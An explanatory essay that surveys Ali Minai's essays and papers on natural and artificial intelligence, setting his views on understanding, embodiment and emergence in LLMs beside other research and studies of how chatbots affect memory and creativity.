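# Ali Minai's essays on intelligence, artificial intelligence and complex systems

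## Who is Ali Minai, and what does he mean by intelligence?

Ali Minai is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Cincinnati, where he works on neural networks, computational neuroscience and complex systems. He also writes essays for the web magazine 3 Quarks Daily. In several essays about artificial intelligence, he discusses whether machines understand anything, whether the programs behind chatbots are intelligent, how those programs affect knowledge and trust, and how dangerous they might become.

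For his doctorate at the University of Virginia, which he finished in 1991, he studied the robustness of feed-forward neural networks. He then spent two years in William B. Levy's laboratory there, working on computational models of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that animals use for memory and navigation. He has been at Cincinnati since 1993. The International Neural Network Society's short biography, *Ali Minai*, also lists him as director of Cincinnati's Complex Adaptive Systems Laboratory and as the society's president in 2015–16.

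Many of the ideas in Minai's essays started in his research. His CV, the International Neural Network Society's *Ali A. Minai*, includes a 2001 review of how hippocampal cells code for places, a 2009 model of how people come up with ideas and a 2012 model of how muscles work in groups. His University of Cincinnati profile, *Ali A. Minai, Ph.D*, lists the relationship between natural and artificial intelligence as one of the two main concerns of his current research.

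Two of Minai's essays deal most directly with what he means by intelligence. *What AI Fails to Understand – For Now* was published on 18 February 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT. *To Build a Terminator* is about how bodies relate to intelligence. A 2023 academic paper makes arguments on the same themes at length, and a 2025 position paper discusses how far artificial agents could be expected to share human aims.

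### Three terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit takes numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function f to the sum, giving the output f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The network stores what it has learned in the weights. In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. "Feed-forward" means that signals travel only from input to output. Robustness is how well the network maintains its output when the inputs are noisy or some units fail.

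A large language model (LLM), like the one behind ChatGPT, is a very big neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word.

A complex system has many components that interact nonlinearly, which means that small causes can have large effects and large causes can have small ones. The components also organise themselves on a large scale without explicit design or control, which researchers call self-organisation. An ant colony is a standard example, since no ant has a plan of the nest. Minai also classes brains and human societies as complex systems. Researchers call a property of the whole system emergent when no single part has it and it depends on how the parts interact.

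### Intelligence as something animals have

Minai uses "intelligence" to mean a capacity that helps an animal survive and reproduce by exploiting its environment. He states this view most fully in *Deep Intelligence* (2023), a position paper in the journal *Cognitive Computation*. Its examples are a spider weaving a web, an octopus changing colour to hide, a leopard stalking deer and a person shopping for groceries, all of which he considers intelligent, at different levels. In his account, reasoning, planning and language, which most AI researchers have treated as central to intelligence, appeared very late and depend on everything that came before them.

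He calls this "natural intelligence" and gives it seven features:

- Autonomy: behaviour arises between the animal and its surroundings, and the animal's own drives and emotions steer it.
- Integrity: intelligence belongs to the whole animal, which never has to stitch together separate reports from its eyes, its memory and its feelings.
- Fluency: the animal perceives, acts and learns in real time, often from very little experience.
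- Adaptivity: it changes through learning, but also through growth and, over generations, through evolution.
- Versatility: one brain and body perform all the functions.
- Resilience: the animal copes with situations it did not expect.
- Evolvability: the design can grow more complex over hundreds of millions of years without falling apart on the way.

Minai counts a system as intelligent only if it has all seven to some degree, and he thinks it absurd to call a single function such as vision or language intelligent. He found almost none of the seven in the celebrated AI systems of the time, apart from a narrow form of adaptivity. He holds that natural intelligence is "always general, even at the simplest level", so a frog has a generality that a champion Go program lacks. He therefore uses animals as his yardstick for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can act intelligently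 across the full range of tasks and situations.

Minai sees no essential difference between thinking and acting. He describes both as patterns of activity that form across networks, which consist of neurons in thought and also include muscles and bones in action. Most of this happens automatically. Keith Stanovich and Richard West coined the terms System 1, for fast, automatic mental processes, and System 2, for slow, deliberate ones, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made them famous. Minai extends both terms to action. In his account, System 2 is a set of layers that evolution added to an older System 1, mainly in the lineage leading to humans.

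Minai explains how a body with slow nerves can act quickly and well through synergies, which are ready-made patterns of coordination. Suppose a limb has 20 muscles, each with ten possible levels of activation. A controller that sets every muscle separately faces 10²⁰ combinations. But if the wiring of the spinal cord ties the muscles into four groups, s₁ to s₄, each with its own fixed profile of activation, then the state of the limb is c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + c₃s₃ + c₄s₄, and the brain has to choose only the four numbers c₁ to c₄. At ten levels each, that makes 10⁴ combinations. (The figures are invented, but the principle is standard in the study of movement.) The animal loses most of the conceivable movements but keeps a repertoire rich enough to live on. Minai thinks that perception, memory and thought also work by selecting and combining existing modules. That is a bolder claim, and the evidence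 for synergies is clearest in movement.

The modules come from four processes that run at different speeds. Evolution, the slowest, gives each species structures that suit its world, such as the connections in the visual cortex that let a young mammal learn visual features very quickly. Development then builds the individual in stages. An infant gains control of its body a few abilities at a time, coordinating them with earlier ones before more arrive, which turns an impossible learning problem into a series of manageable ones. Learning in the nervous system builds on this, and finally the animal assembles its behaviour from moment to moment. Minai complains that most machine learning packs all four processes into adjusting the weights of a network that starts with almost no knowledge, which he sees as the reason it needs so much data.

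### What the 2019 essay says about understanding

*What AI Fails to Understand – For Now* discusses the familiar complaint that computers calculate without understanding. Minai sorts most work in AI into two approaches. In the algorithmic approach, researchers look for the procedure that solves a problem and program it into the machine step by step. In the pattern-recognition approach, they let the machine find regularities in data, usually with a neural network.

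He calls both reductionist. His reasons are clearest in the later paper, which argues that neural networks, introduced as a rebellion against hand-written rules, replaced serial, symbolic algorithms with parallel ones learned from data. They kept the deeper assumption that the function of intelligence can be separated from the living thing that has it. Researchers then divide that function into tasks and build a system for each. Adding the tasks together does not recover the whole, because any list of what an intelligent agent must do leaves out at least one more task.

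In the essay, understanding is a kind of recognition that also generates new ideas. A driver recognises a "bridge closed" sign by classifying it correctly, and understands it if it also brings to mind at once the ferry and the friend who will now be late. This view draws on the idea of the mind as a store of memories that recombine, which Minai discusses at greater length elsewhere. It also fits his laboratory's long-running work on models of idea generation.

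His example of a machine falling short is word2vec, a method that researchers at Google published in 2013 for turning words into lists of numbers, or vectors. Its usual form works by prediction. Every word w has a vector v_w, every possible neighbour c has a vector u_c, and the model gives the probability of finding c near w as

P(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ exp(u_c′ · v_w),

where the sum runs over all words c′ in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the vectors until the neighbours that really occur in the text get high probabilities. Words that keep similar company therefore end up with similar vectors, and with ordinary text the results can look remarkably like knowledge of meaning. The best-known case is that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen".

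Train the same method on hotel reviews, and "king" leads to "kingsize".

A toy version shows why. Instead of learning vectors by prediction, it counts how often a word appears near "bed", "room" and "crown". In hotel reviews, "king" might score (9, 6, 0) and "kingsize" (8, 4, 0). The cosine of the angle between these vectors, a common measure of similarity that reaches 1 when they point the same way, is about 0.99. In a library of novels and histories, "king" might score (1, 2, 9) and "monarch" (0, 1, 8), which also gives a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine between this "king" and the "kingsize" of the reviews is only about 0.19. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and "king" gets different neighbours because the texts are different.

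Minai makes this point with an image from Tennyson, which ArtsJournal's *Here's A Good Primer On The Challenges (And Accomplishments So Far)* (2019) picked out when it recommended the essay. The Lady of Shalott is under a curse that lets her see the world only in a mirror, and she weaves what she sees into her web. Minai says AI is in the same position, with data as its mirror, "dim, distorting, and often deceptive". A program whose only information about kings comes from hotel reviews cannot discover that the reviews leave something out.

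Minai does not conclude from this that machines cannot understand, and the title includes the words "for now". He argues that if a machine behaved intelligently in every respect, anyone who still insisted that it lacked real understanding would be asking for something beyond what any physical system does. He considers this a kind of dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are separate things.

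### From screwdrivers to animals

The target of Minai's criticism had grown by the time of *Deep Intelligence*, which he submitted in June 2022. The paper appeared online in March 2023, with ChatGPT already among its references. Minai expected the dominant methods to keep succeeding and become far better than people at many specific and extremely complex problems that we associate with human intelligence, but he did not expect them to achieve natural intelligence.

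Some of his reasons concern performance. The systems of that time needed huge amounts of data, did poorly on cases unlike their training examples and had trouble with cause and effect. Newer models could overcome these limitations. His other reasons are more fundamental. A deep-learning system, he writes, uses up its capacity to learn as it converges on a solution, whereas an animal builds on what it has learned and becomes more capable of learning. The system also has no motives of its own and serves purposes that its users define.

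The alternative he proposes, "deep intelligence", is a research programme, not a working system. Engineers would begin with a simple agent that already perceives, thinks and acts as an integrated whole, and let it learn what it can in a limited environment. They would then add some complexity by duplicating, splitting or enlarging its modules, let it learn again, and repeat the process. They would not try to re-run evolution, which he calls impossible. They would need stocks of modules, architectures, learning mechanisms and growth rules, all drawn from animal biology. Supervised learning would come later, just as a child takes piano lessons only after learning to use its hands.

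There is little evidence that this would work. The paper's main result from Minai's own laboratory is a model of a simplified hippocampus, built by Adedapo Alabi, Dieter Vanderelst and Minai. The model first learned, quickly and without supervision, units that each respond to a particular place. After that, it could learn a route to a goal from a single trial. This supports the claim that good groundwork makes later learning fast, but it is only one skill in one simple model, and the paper's main criticism of AI is that success at single skills does not add up to intelligence.

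Minai concludes that as long as people build AI purely to serve human purposes, they will get "glorified screwdrivers". A system with natural intelligence, he argues, would have its own purposes, probably ones that nobody could explain. He grants that such a system might not be useful and could be dangerous, and he takes up that worry in his later proposals for safe agents.

### Two kinds of dualism

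The essay and the paper are somewhat inconsistent about what makes someone a dualist. In 2019 the dualist is someone who sees intelligent behaviour and demands something more, while in 2023 it is someone who thinks that intelligence can be separated from its biological substrate. But a person who cares only about behaviour should accept that separation if the behaviour survives.

*Machine understanding*, a 2026 interdisciplinary review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, makes a useful distinction between two basic accounts of what it takes for a system to understand something. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what the system can do, while on a model-based account it consists in what the system has inside, such as a representation of how the parts of the thing depend on each other. Either account can also require that the system acquired its ability or model through the right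 causal history, or that it has some relevant conscious experience.

Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. If understanding is just test performance, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Most people will feel that this is wrong. On a model-based account, it is wrong because EQUATION represents how distance depends on time and the table does not.

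In 2019, Minai seems to judge intelligence by abilities. He still doesn't have to credit LOOK-UP with understanding, because he requires understanding to produce new ideas, and a table produces only what someone put in it. LOOK-UP can't answer a question about a time that isn't in its list. A table so vast that it never runs out is a harder case for him. The philosopher Ned Block suggested that a system relying on look-up tables might mimic intelligence without having any. Agreeing with Block requires looking inside the machine, which, on a strict reading of the essay, is already the first step towards dualism. But what is inside a machine is as physical as what comes out of it, so a person can care about mechanism without believing in souls. The charge of dualism applies only to people who think intelligence needs a non-physical ingredient, which those who ask for a different mechanism don't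 claim.

The paper does consider internal workings. Minai credits an animal with a single model of how its world works, which is a model-based idea. He also says that animals ground meaning in experience of their physical environment, which is a requirement about causal history. The two texts are consistent if the later claim is about engineering, so that intelligent behaviour is all we should require, but only something built like an animal will in fact produce it. This is probably the most charitable reading, and it means that a sufficiently capable machine without a body could prove the view wrong.

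In their review, Chen and colleagues insist that a question about understanding should name its target, which also helps with the hotel example. On an ability-based account, word2vec trained on hotel reviews understands fairly well how hotel guests use the word "king", but it plainly doesn't understand the English word. The example therefore shows that the training text was narrow, and a broader text would fix that particular mistake. Whether any amount of text could make up for never having seen a bed is a separate issue, which is part of the question of how words get their meaning in an LLM.

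Minai says little about consciousness and does not include it among his seven features. He mentions that more complex animals have goals they perceive subjectively, and that drives and emotions steer behaviour, but he does not say whether a system must feel anything to be intelligent. Chen and colleagues report that philosophers disagree over whether understanding requires consciousness. Some recent writers think the experience of imagining is essential. For example, someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth can understand this in another way after seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Minai's remark about dualism suggests he is impatient with adding such requirements, but it would be a stretch to read a theory of consciousness into it.

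### Does intelligence need a body?

*Deep Intelligence* begins its positive case by observing that only animals with central nervous systems have natural intelligence. That is true, but it can only show where intelligence arose, not which of the traits these animals share are necessary for it. They all have bodies, but they also all have cells, need food and descend from common ancestors.

So the argument has to rest on what a body does. One of Minai's arguments is that an animal's experience is consistent because the animal and its surroundings obey the same laws of physics. What it sees, hears and touches always fits together, and lessons from one situation carry over to the next. A dataset, by contrast, is someone's selection, with gaps and distortions. This is a good argument against learning from hotel reviews, but a weaker one against learning without a body in general, since video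 and recordings from other people's robots also come from a world that obeys physics. Minai objects to a simulated agent that is "not necessarily" bound by physical law, but one could build a simulation that is.

Another argument concerns the inheritance that makes fast learning possible. Children born with severe paralysis are an awkward case here, because they can grow up to talk and reason like anyone else without ever having crawled or grasped. Minai could fairly reply that they have senses, and brains that evolution shaped in moving bodies over hundreds of millions of years. But then much of their ability comes from that inheritance rather than from their own movement, and an engineer might supply an inheritance by other means, including a very large and expensive amount of training.

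A body gives an animal a stake in what happens, and this is the hardest thing about a body to replace. An animal that misjudges its surroundings goes hungry or gets eaten, which is why it has drives. If intelligence includes having purposes of one's own, a system that wants nothing and cannot be harmed is not intelligent, however well it answers questions. But this conclusion depends on Minai's definition of intelligence, which includes autonomy from the start. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to solve many kinds of hard problems can accept everything he says about animals and still deny that a problem-solver needs to want anything.

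Minai's argument is a strong explanation of how animals become so capable with so little data. It also gives good reason to expect trouble when a system that has learned about the world only from datasets has to control a real body with many joints. He offers much less support for the claim that there is no other route to general intelligence, and he hedges it himself, writing that getting there by the dominant methods "will not be possible (or will be extremely difficult)". That qualification weakens the claim considerably, because something extremely difficult may still get done if enough people with enough money want it.

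## Does he think large language models are generally intelligent?

Minai does not think LLMs are generally intelligent, but he thinks they have abilities nobody built into them, and he objects to people who dismiss those abilities as a trick. He explains this in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a two-part essay published in 2023, which partly corrects his earlier essay, *Love and Loathing in the Time of ChatGPT*.

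### What a model learns from predicting words

During its basic training, an LLM receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If the true next word is w, the error is −log P(w), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce this error. Raising P(w) from 0.02 to 0.2 cuts the error from about 3.9 to about 1.6.

Minai's example is the unfinished sentence "Bill and Mary went downtown to". "See", "buy" and "the" are all plausible next words and "of" is not, so a network that predicts well must somehow reflect English grammar in its weights. To rank "shop" above "plough", it must also reflect something about downtowns. If the sentence comes from a story in which Mary needs a wedding dress, the best guess may depend on a fact from several pages earlier. Nobody programs any of this into the network, which develops it in training because doing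 so lowers the prediction error.

Minai calls a property emergent if it belongs only to the system as a whole, depends on a particular pattern of interaction among the parts, and arises through self-organisation. An LLM's command of grammar easily meets the first two conditions. No single weight contains any grammar, and shuffling the same weights among the connections would destroy the model's command of it. Minai admits that the third condition is harder to meet, because training is optimisation, in which engineers choose a quantity and a procedure minimises it. He replies by comparing training with evolution, which also optimises, in a sense, and produced the standard examples of emergence.

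The comparison helps him because engineers specify the error to be reduced, not the grammar. But they also supply the training text, which already has grammatical structure. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) treats this as the central difficulty. It distinguishes "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts following simple rules produce something complicated, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system draws its structure from a complicated environment. Water molecules forming a fluid are an example of the first kind, and brains, economies and LLMs are examples of the second. The paper says we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had programmed it into a network.

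They do not rule it out, however. Their examples of knowledge-in emergence include flocking birds, which were shaped by evolution. They require evidence from inside the system, not just good performance, that a new and simpler description has become available. For example, fluid dynamics predicts how water flows from quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking molecules.

Minai does have some evidence of this sort. He relies on *Emergent linguistic structure in artificial neural networks trained by self-supervision*, a 2020 study by Christopher Manning, Kevin Clark and colleagues of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT was trained without grammatical labels, by hiding some of the words in a text and having the network guess them using the words on both sides.

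The researchers first examined its attention heads, the components that determine how much each word's representation draws on every other word in the passage. Some heads had specialised. One linked direct objects to their verbs correctly about 87% of the time, whereas always choosing the word at a fixed distance was correct about 40% of the time.

They also looked for whole sentence structures. In "The dogs behind the fence bark", the word "fence" stands next to "bark", but grammatically "bark" belongs with "dogs". Linguists draw such relations as a tree, and the distance between two words is the number of links separating them. BERT represents words i and j by vectors h_i and h_j. The researchers looked for a single matrix B that would make

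‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j

for every pair of words in every sentence. They found one that recovered roughly four-fifths of the links.

This is impressive, but it doesn't show that BERT uses the information. The researchers used trees drawn by linguists to fit B, so the result shows only that the information is present in a simple form. BERT also fills gaps in text, whereas a chatbot's model predicts the next word, so the evidence applies to chatbots only by analogy. Krakauer and colleagues raise a doubt similar to the first about OthelloGPT, a network that formed an internal representation of the Othello board after being trained only on legal moves in the game. They call it a possible case of emergence, because they think the evidence that the network relied on that representation was weak, and because another study described the supposed model of the board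 as a large "bag of heuristics".

None of this depends on sudden leaps in ability, which is what AI researchers have usually meant by "emergence". Minai's conditions don't mention such leaps, and Krakauer and colleagues also say that emergence does not require them. In one often-quoted case, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Part of such a leap can come from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score rises from 6% to 66%.

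### Meaning for whom?

Minai distinguishes two kinds of emergence. Contingent emergence exists only for certain observers. For example, a word has meaning only for people who know the language. Essential emergence has physical consequences regardless of who observes it, and his example is life.

The meaning of a chatbot's answer is contingent in this sense, so a sceptic could argue that readers supply all of it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made a similar argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They wrote that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning", and that people take the result for communication because they are used to language coming from a mind.

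In *Love and Loathing in the Time of ChatGPT*, Minai called this critique justified, with a reservation, but in *The Ghost in the Machine* he calls it invalid. His account of emergence explains why the second verdict is better. "It only predicts the next word" describes the task, and a simple task, such as leaving descendants, can require complicated machinery. The critique is also harder to sustain when a model's output goes to another machine. If an LLM writes a program and the program runs, it has effects in the world whether or not anybody has read the code.

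Minai also softened his agreement with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who argues that a system cannot learn about causes from correlations alone. For example, a low barometer reading predicts rain, so P(rain | low reading) is high. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause rain, so P(rain | do(low reading)), where "do" marks an intervention, is the ordinary chance of rain. Observation of barometers and weather alone cannot distinguish the two probabilities.

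Pearl's point is correct as mathematics, but it applies less neatly to text. People write down what happened when they intervened, and they write physics textbooks, repair manuals and accident reports that state causes outright. A network trained on such writing has access to the results of those interventions, even if it makes none itself. Researchers have to test how well it applies them to new cases.

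### What Minai thinks is missing

Minai still thinks that LLMs lack a lot, starting with grounding. In the 1950s, the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, which is now called the distributional hypothesis. Word2vec, the method in Minai's 2019 essay, applies this idea by giving each word one vector. An LLM goes further and computes a new representation each time a word occurs, so "burn" is represented differently in "burn a disc" and "burn your hand".

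Minai uses the word "burn" as an example of what this leaves out. An LLM can connect the word with fire, blisters and cold water, but it has never been burnt. Its meanings consist of relations to other words, whereas an animal's meanings come from things that have happened to it.

Bender and Alexander Koller made a stronger version of this argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined an octopus that taps the undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. Then a bear chases the other person, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

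The story is persuasive partly because the octopus has read so little. An LLM has read many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons, and it can give sensible advice about them. The argument predicts that it would fail at this, so the argument can hold only for practical questions that no amount of description can answer, if there are any. How hard to grip a wet glass may be one. But people born unable to feel pain can use the word "burn" correctly and give good advice about stoves. They lack an experience that most speakers have, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Minai could answer that they have plenty of other experience to build on. That is true, but his claim then becomes one about how much grounding is enough.

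He also points out that LLMs have no emotions or motives of their own, which is enough to rule them out under his definition of intelligence.

His remaining objection is that a typical LLM is a stack of dozens of layers with the same design, while a brain has many regions with different cells and wiring. This is a fair description of how engineers design the network, but it leaves out what training does to it. The study of BERT found that attention heads of identical design did different grammatical jobs. If a uniform network can specialise through learning, its initial uniformity is only weak evidence about what it can eventually do.

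### The case that LLMs already are AGI

Four scholars at the University of California San Diego have reached the opposite conclusion from Minai's. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields run from philosophy to machine learning, argued in a Comment for *Nature* that current LLMs already constitute AGI. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes their method as a series of increasingly demanding levels of evidence:

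- At the Turing-test level, a system needs basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test at San Diego reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- At the expert level, it needs gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning.
- At the superhuman level, it needs revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

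They judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels and that the third is more than general intelligence requires. They mainly argue that it is unfair to expect AGI to be perfect, since no person knows everything or can do every task, and people have false memories and biases. "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too," Chen says.

The four scholars cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, to argue that intelligence does not need a body. His case shows that a mind can do without movement once it has formed, but it is less useful against Minai because Hawking grew up with a working body. The scholars also say that autonomy makes responsible design urgent but adds nothing to intelligence, and this is their main disagreement with Minai. They would credit a system with intelligence for solving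 other people's problems, while Minai wants to know whether it has any problems of its own.

Krakauer and colleagues come closer to Minai's conclusion, but by a different argument. They think LLMs at best show emergent capabilities, which they distinguish from emergent intelligence. A calculator is extremely capable, but nobody calls it intelligent, because it cannot recognize that one of its methods resembles another and adapt it, as people can. For example, the inverse-square law appears in gravity, electrostatics and acoustics, so a physicist who has understood it in one field can apply it in the others. On this view, intelligence means doing more with less by finding compact ideas and reusing them, while spending little energy.

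They also describe an experiment in which monkeys and humans learned pairings between arbitrary symbols in two different contexts. Both could learn by trial and error, and as they learned, neurons in the hippocampus came to represent which context applied. In humans, being told the rule could produce the same change within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has yet shown this kind of instruction-driven reorganisation in an LLM. A prompt can immediately change what an LLM does without changing its weights, so the open question is whether the internal change resembles the human one.

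A drawback of their standard is that it makes efficiency part of the definition of intelligence. A mathematician who needed the output of a power station to think would be very inefficient, but if the theorems were deep and new, most people would still call the work intelligent.

### "Alien" or "strange"?

Minai expects machine intelligence to be "alien", a word the San Diego scholars also use. He reasons that a system with a different structure, a different history and no animal needs will probably not think like an animal, however fluent its English is.

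In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) focus more on the pattern of abilities. They call an intelligence strange if it is superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and sometimes combines brilliant insights with errors that few people would make. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. They say this ability comes in degrees but can't be reduced to a single scale without arbitrary choices.

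An invented example shows the problem. An LLM scores 9 out of 10 for proofs, 4 for vision and 1 for movement, and an ape scores 0, 8 and 9. With equal weights, the ape wins by 5.7 to 4.7. If proofs count for half the total and the other two for a quarter each, the LLM wins by 5.75 to 4.25, even though the individual scores are the same.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask, "Why aren't apes the standard for AGI?" Minai might welcome the question, since he takes animals as his standard, but they ask it to show that any one species makes a poor standard. Humans are helpless in the deep sea, and blaming a language model for being unable to climb a tree is a bit like a dolphin blaming us for our poor echolocation. If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, "Are LLMs generally intelligent?" has no simple answer, and Minai's seven features describe one important way of being intelligent among several. But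 if every failure can be put down to strangeness, it becomes hard to say what would show that a system is simply not very intelligent. They can reply that failures still count against a system's intelligence when they spread across many goals and environments.

### His forecasts and the evidence since 2023

In *The Ghost in the Machine*, Minai predicts that AI programmers, lawyers and physicians will arrive before useful household robots. He is applying Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that computers could more easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts than match a one-year-old at perception and movement. Moravec argued that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

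The forecast has done well so far. AI systems that write software are in everyday commercial use. "AI lawyer" and "AI physician" are harder to score, since a program can do much of the thinking while a licensed person keeps the responsibility. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid home robot, and planned to have people operate it remotely for chores it had not learned. A robot that needs a remote operator for unfamiliar housework falls a little short of what most buyers would call useful. Minai predicted an order and gave no dates, so even if household robotics suddenly succeeded, he would still be right that AI programmers came first.

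Language models have improved at mathematics faster than almost anyone expected in 2023. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The olympiad's problems are new every year, so the models could not simply have memorised the answers.

This counts against the claim that a system built on an LLM must fail at truly new problems, which is how the San Diego scholars summarise the parrot objection. It supports Minai's decision to abandon that objection. Minai's main claim survives, because he had already predicted superhuman results on specific and very complex problems. But it survives rather too easily, because as the list of specific problems gets longer, the denial of general intelligence rests more on motives and bodies and less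 on anything the system fails to do.

Models have also failed at very easy tasks. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues asked four leading models to do things like say whether two circles overlap or count how often two lines cross, and the models often got them wrong. Those models were older than the ones that solved the olympiad problems, but a system that could solve such problems and still failed at these easy tasks would be a good example of strange intelligence. The errors also fit Moravec's paradox, since seeing feels effortless to us.

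These results do not cleanly test what Minai said about learning from text alone. The leading models now also train on images and through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. In mathematics, a program can check the answer and provide the score. A model's success may therefore come from the text, the images or the reinforcement learning. Learning from the consequences of one's actions is also rather close to what Minai thinks animals do and early LLMs did not, so he could count some of the recent progress in his favour. Failures are just as ambiguous, since a model may misread a picture because of how its engineers convert images into numbers rather than because it lacks a body.

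Even in 2023, ChatGPT did not properly test what a model can learn from text alone, because its training already included human ratings. A fair experiment would train two otherwise identical models with the same amount of computation, one on text alone and one with images and practice added, and compare them on problems that were in neither model's training. That would show how much a model can learn from text, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks intelligence requires wanting something.

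## What does he think AI does to knowledge and trust?

In *Google It! The Internet and the Nature of Knowing*, Minai argues that people who leave knowledge on the internet instead of memorising it become less inventive. He thinks new ideas come from recombining what a mind already holds. Memorised facts can come to mind together and suggest something new, but a fact on a server stays there until somebody looks for it.

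A mind with n items of knowledge can form n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 100 items give 4,950 pairs and 50 items give 1,225. By this arithmetic, which is not Minai's, someone who leaves half of the 100 items online instead of remembering them loses about three-quarters of the pairs. Nearly all of the pairs are worthless, so the real loss depends on which items the person leaves online.

The discovery of natural selection is a good example of what Minai means. In 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace was ill with fever in what is now Indonesia when he remembered Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which he had read about twelve years earlier, and connected it with the problem of how species change. A search engine would not have helped Wallace much, because he did not know that he needed Malthus.

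### Three objections

Minai considers three objections to his argument. One is that books also stored knowledge outside the mind, and nobody thinks libraries made people stupid. His theory allows the answer that someone who reads a book through takes in a good part of it, while someone who looks up a single fact can forget it a minute later. This answer works for books that people read from cover to cover, but less well for encyclopaedias and tables of logarithms, where people looked things up and forgot them long before the internet. The internet probably made this habit much more common.

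Another objection is that easy access gives people more ideas to draw on. Charles Darwin reached natural selection twenty years before Wallace, shortly after reading Malthus for amusement, and having the book at hand was what helped him. Minai's theory can accommodate this, since Darwin read the book and thought about it. But then the harm comes from one way of using the internet rather than from easy access itself, and a curious person who spends an evening reading about volcanoes online may end up with more ideas to recombine.

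The third objection is that some facts are not worth storing, which is plainly true of telephone numbers. But people can't always tell in advance which facts will matter. Wallace had no reason to think that an essay on human population would one day help him explain beetles. Still, I would be wrong to memorise everything for that reason, because memorising takes effort.

In *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (2015), Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone had participants study one computer file and then another. People remembered more of the second file when they could save the first before moving on, but not when the saving was unreliable. So storing some knowledge outside the head can free a person to learn something else, which weakens the claim that outsourcing always leaves people with less knowledge to use.

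### Does outsourcing make people less inventive?

The best-known evidence on Minai's side is *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. People who typed trivia into a computer remembered less of it if they expected the computer to save it than if they expected the computer to erase it. In 2018, other researchers repeated a different experiment from the paper, which tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, and did not get the same result.

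Chatbots can take over much more than storage, since they also do the recombining. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues tested the effect on memory in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had difficulty quoting from the essay they had just handed in, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. This supports the first half of Minai's argument, that people don't retain what they outsource. The search engine group did as well as the people with no help, however, which is awkward for an essay called *Google It!*

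Harsh Kumar and colleagues came closer to testing the second half of Minai's claim, about invention, in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2025). In one experiment, people thought up unusual uses for everyday objects, first with or without help from a language model, and then all unaided. People with help did better at first, but those who had never had it generally did better in the unaided round. Minai's theory predicts a result like this, although the experiment covered a single short session and he is concerned with habits that last for years.

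Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found a different kind of loss, a loss of variety, in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked about 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories about 8% more novel when the writers could request up to five ideas, and the less creative writers gained the most. These individual gains count against Minai. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more like one another. If everyone draws on the same outside store of ideas, their recombinations will tend to become more alike.

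Studies of teaching suggest that the effect depends heavily on how people use the system. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that they sat without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely removed the harm.

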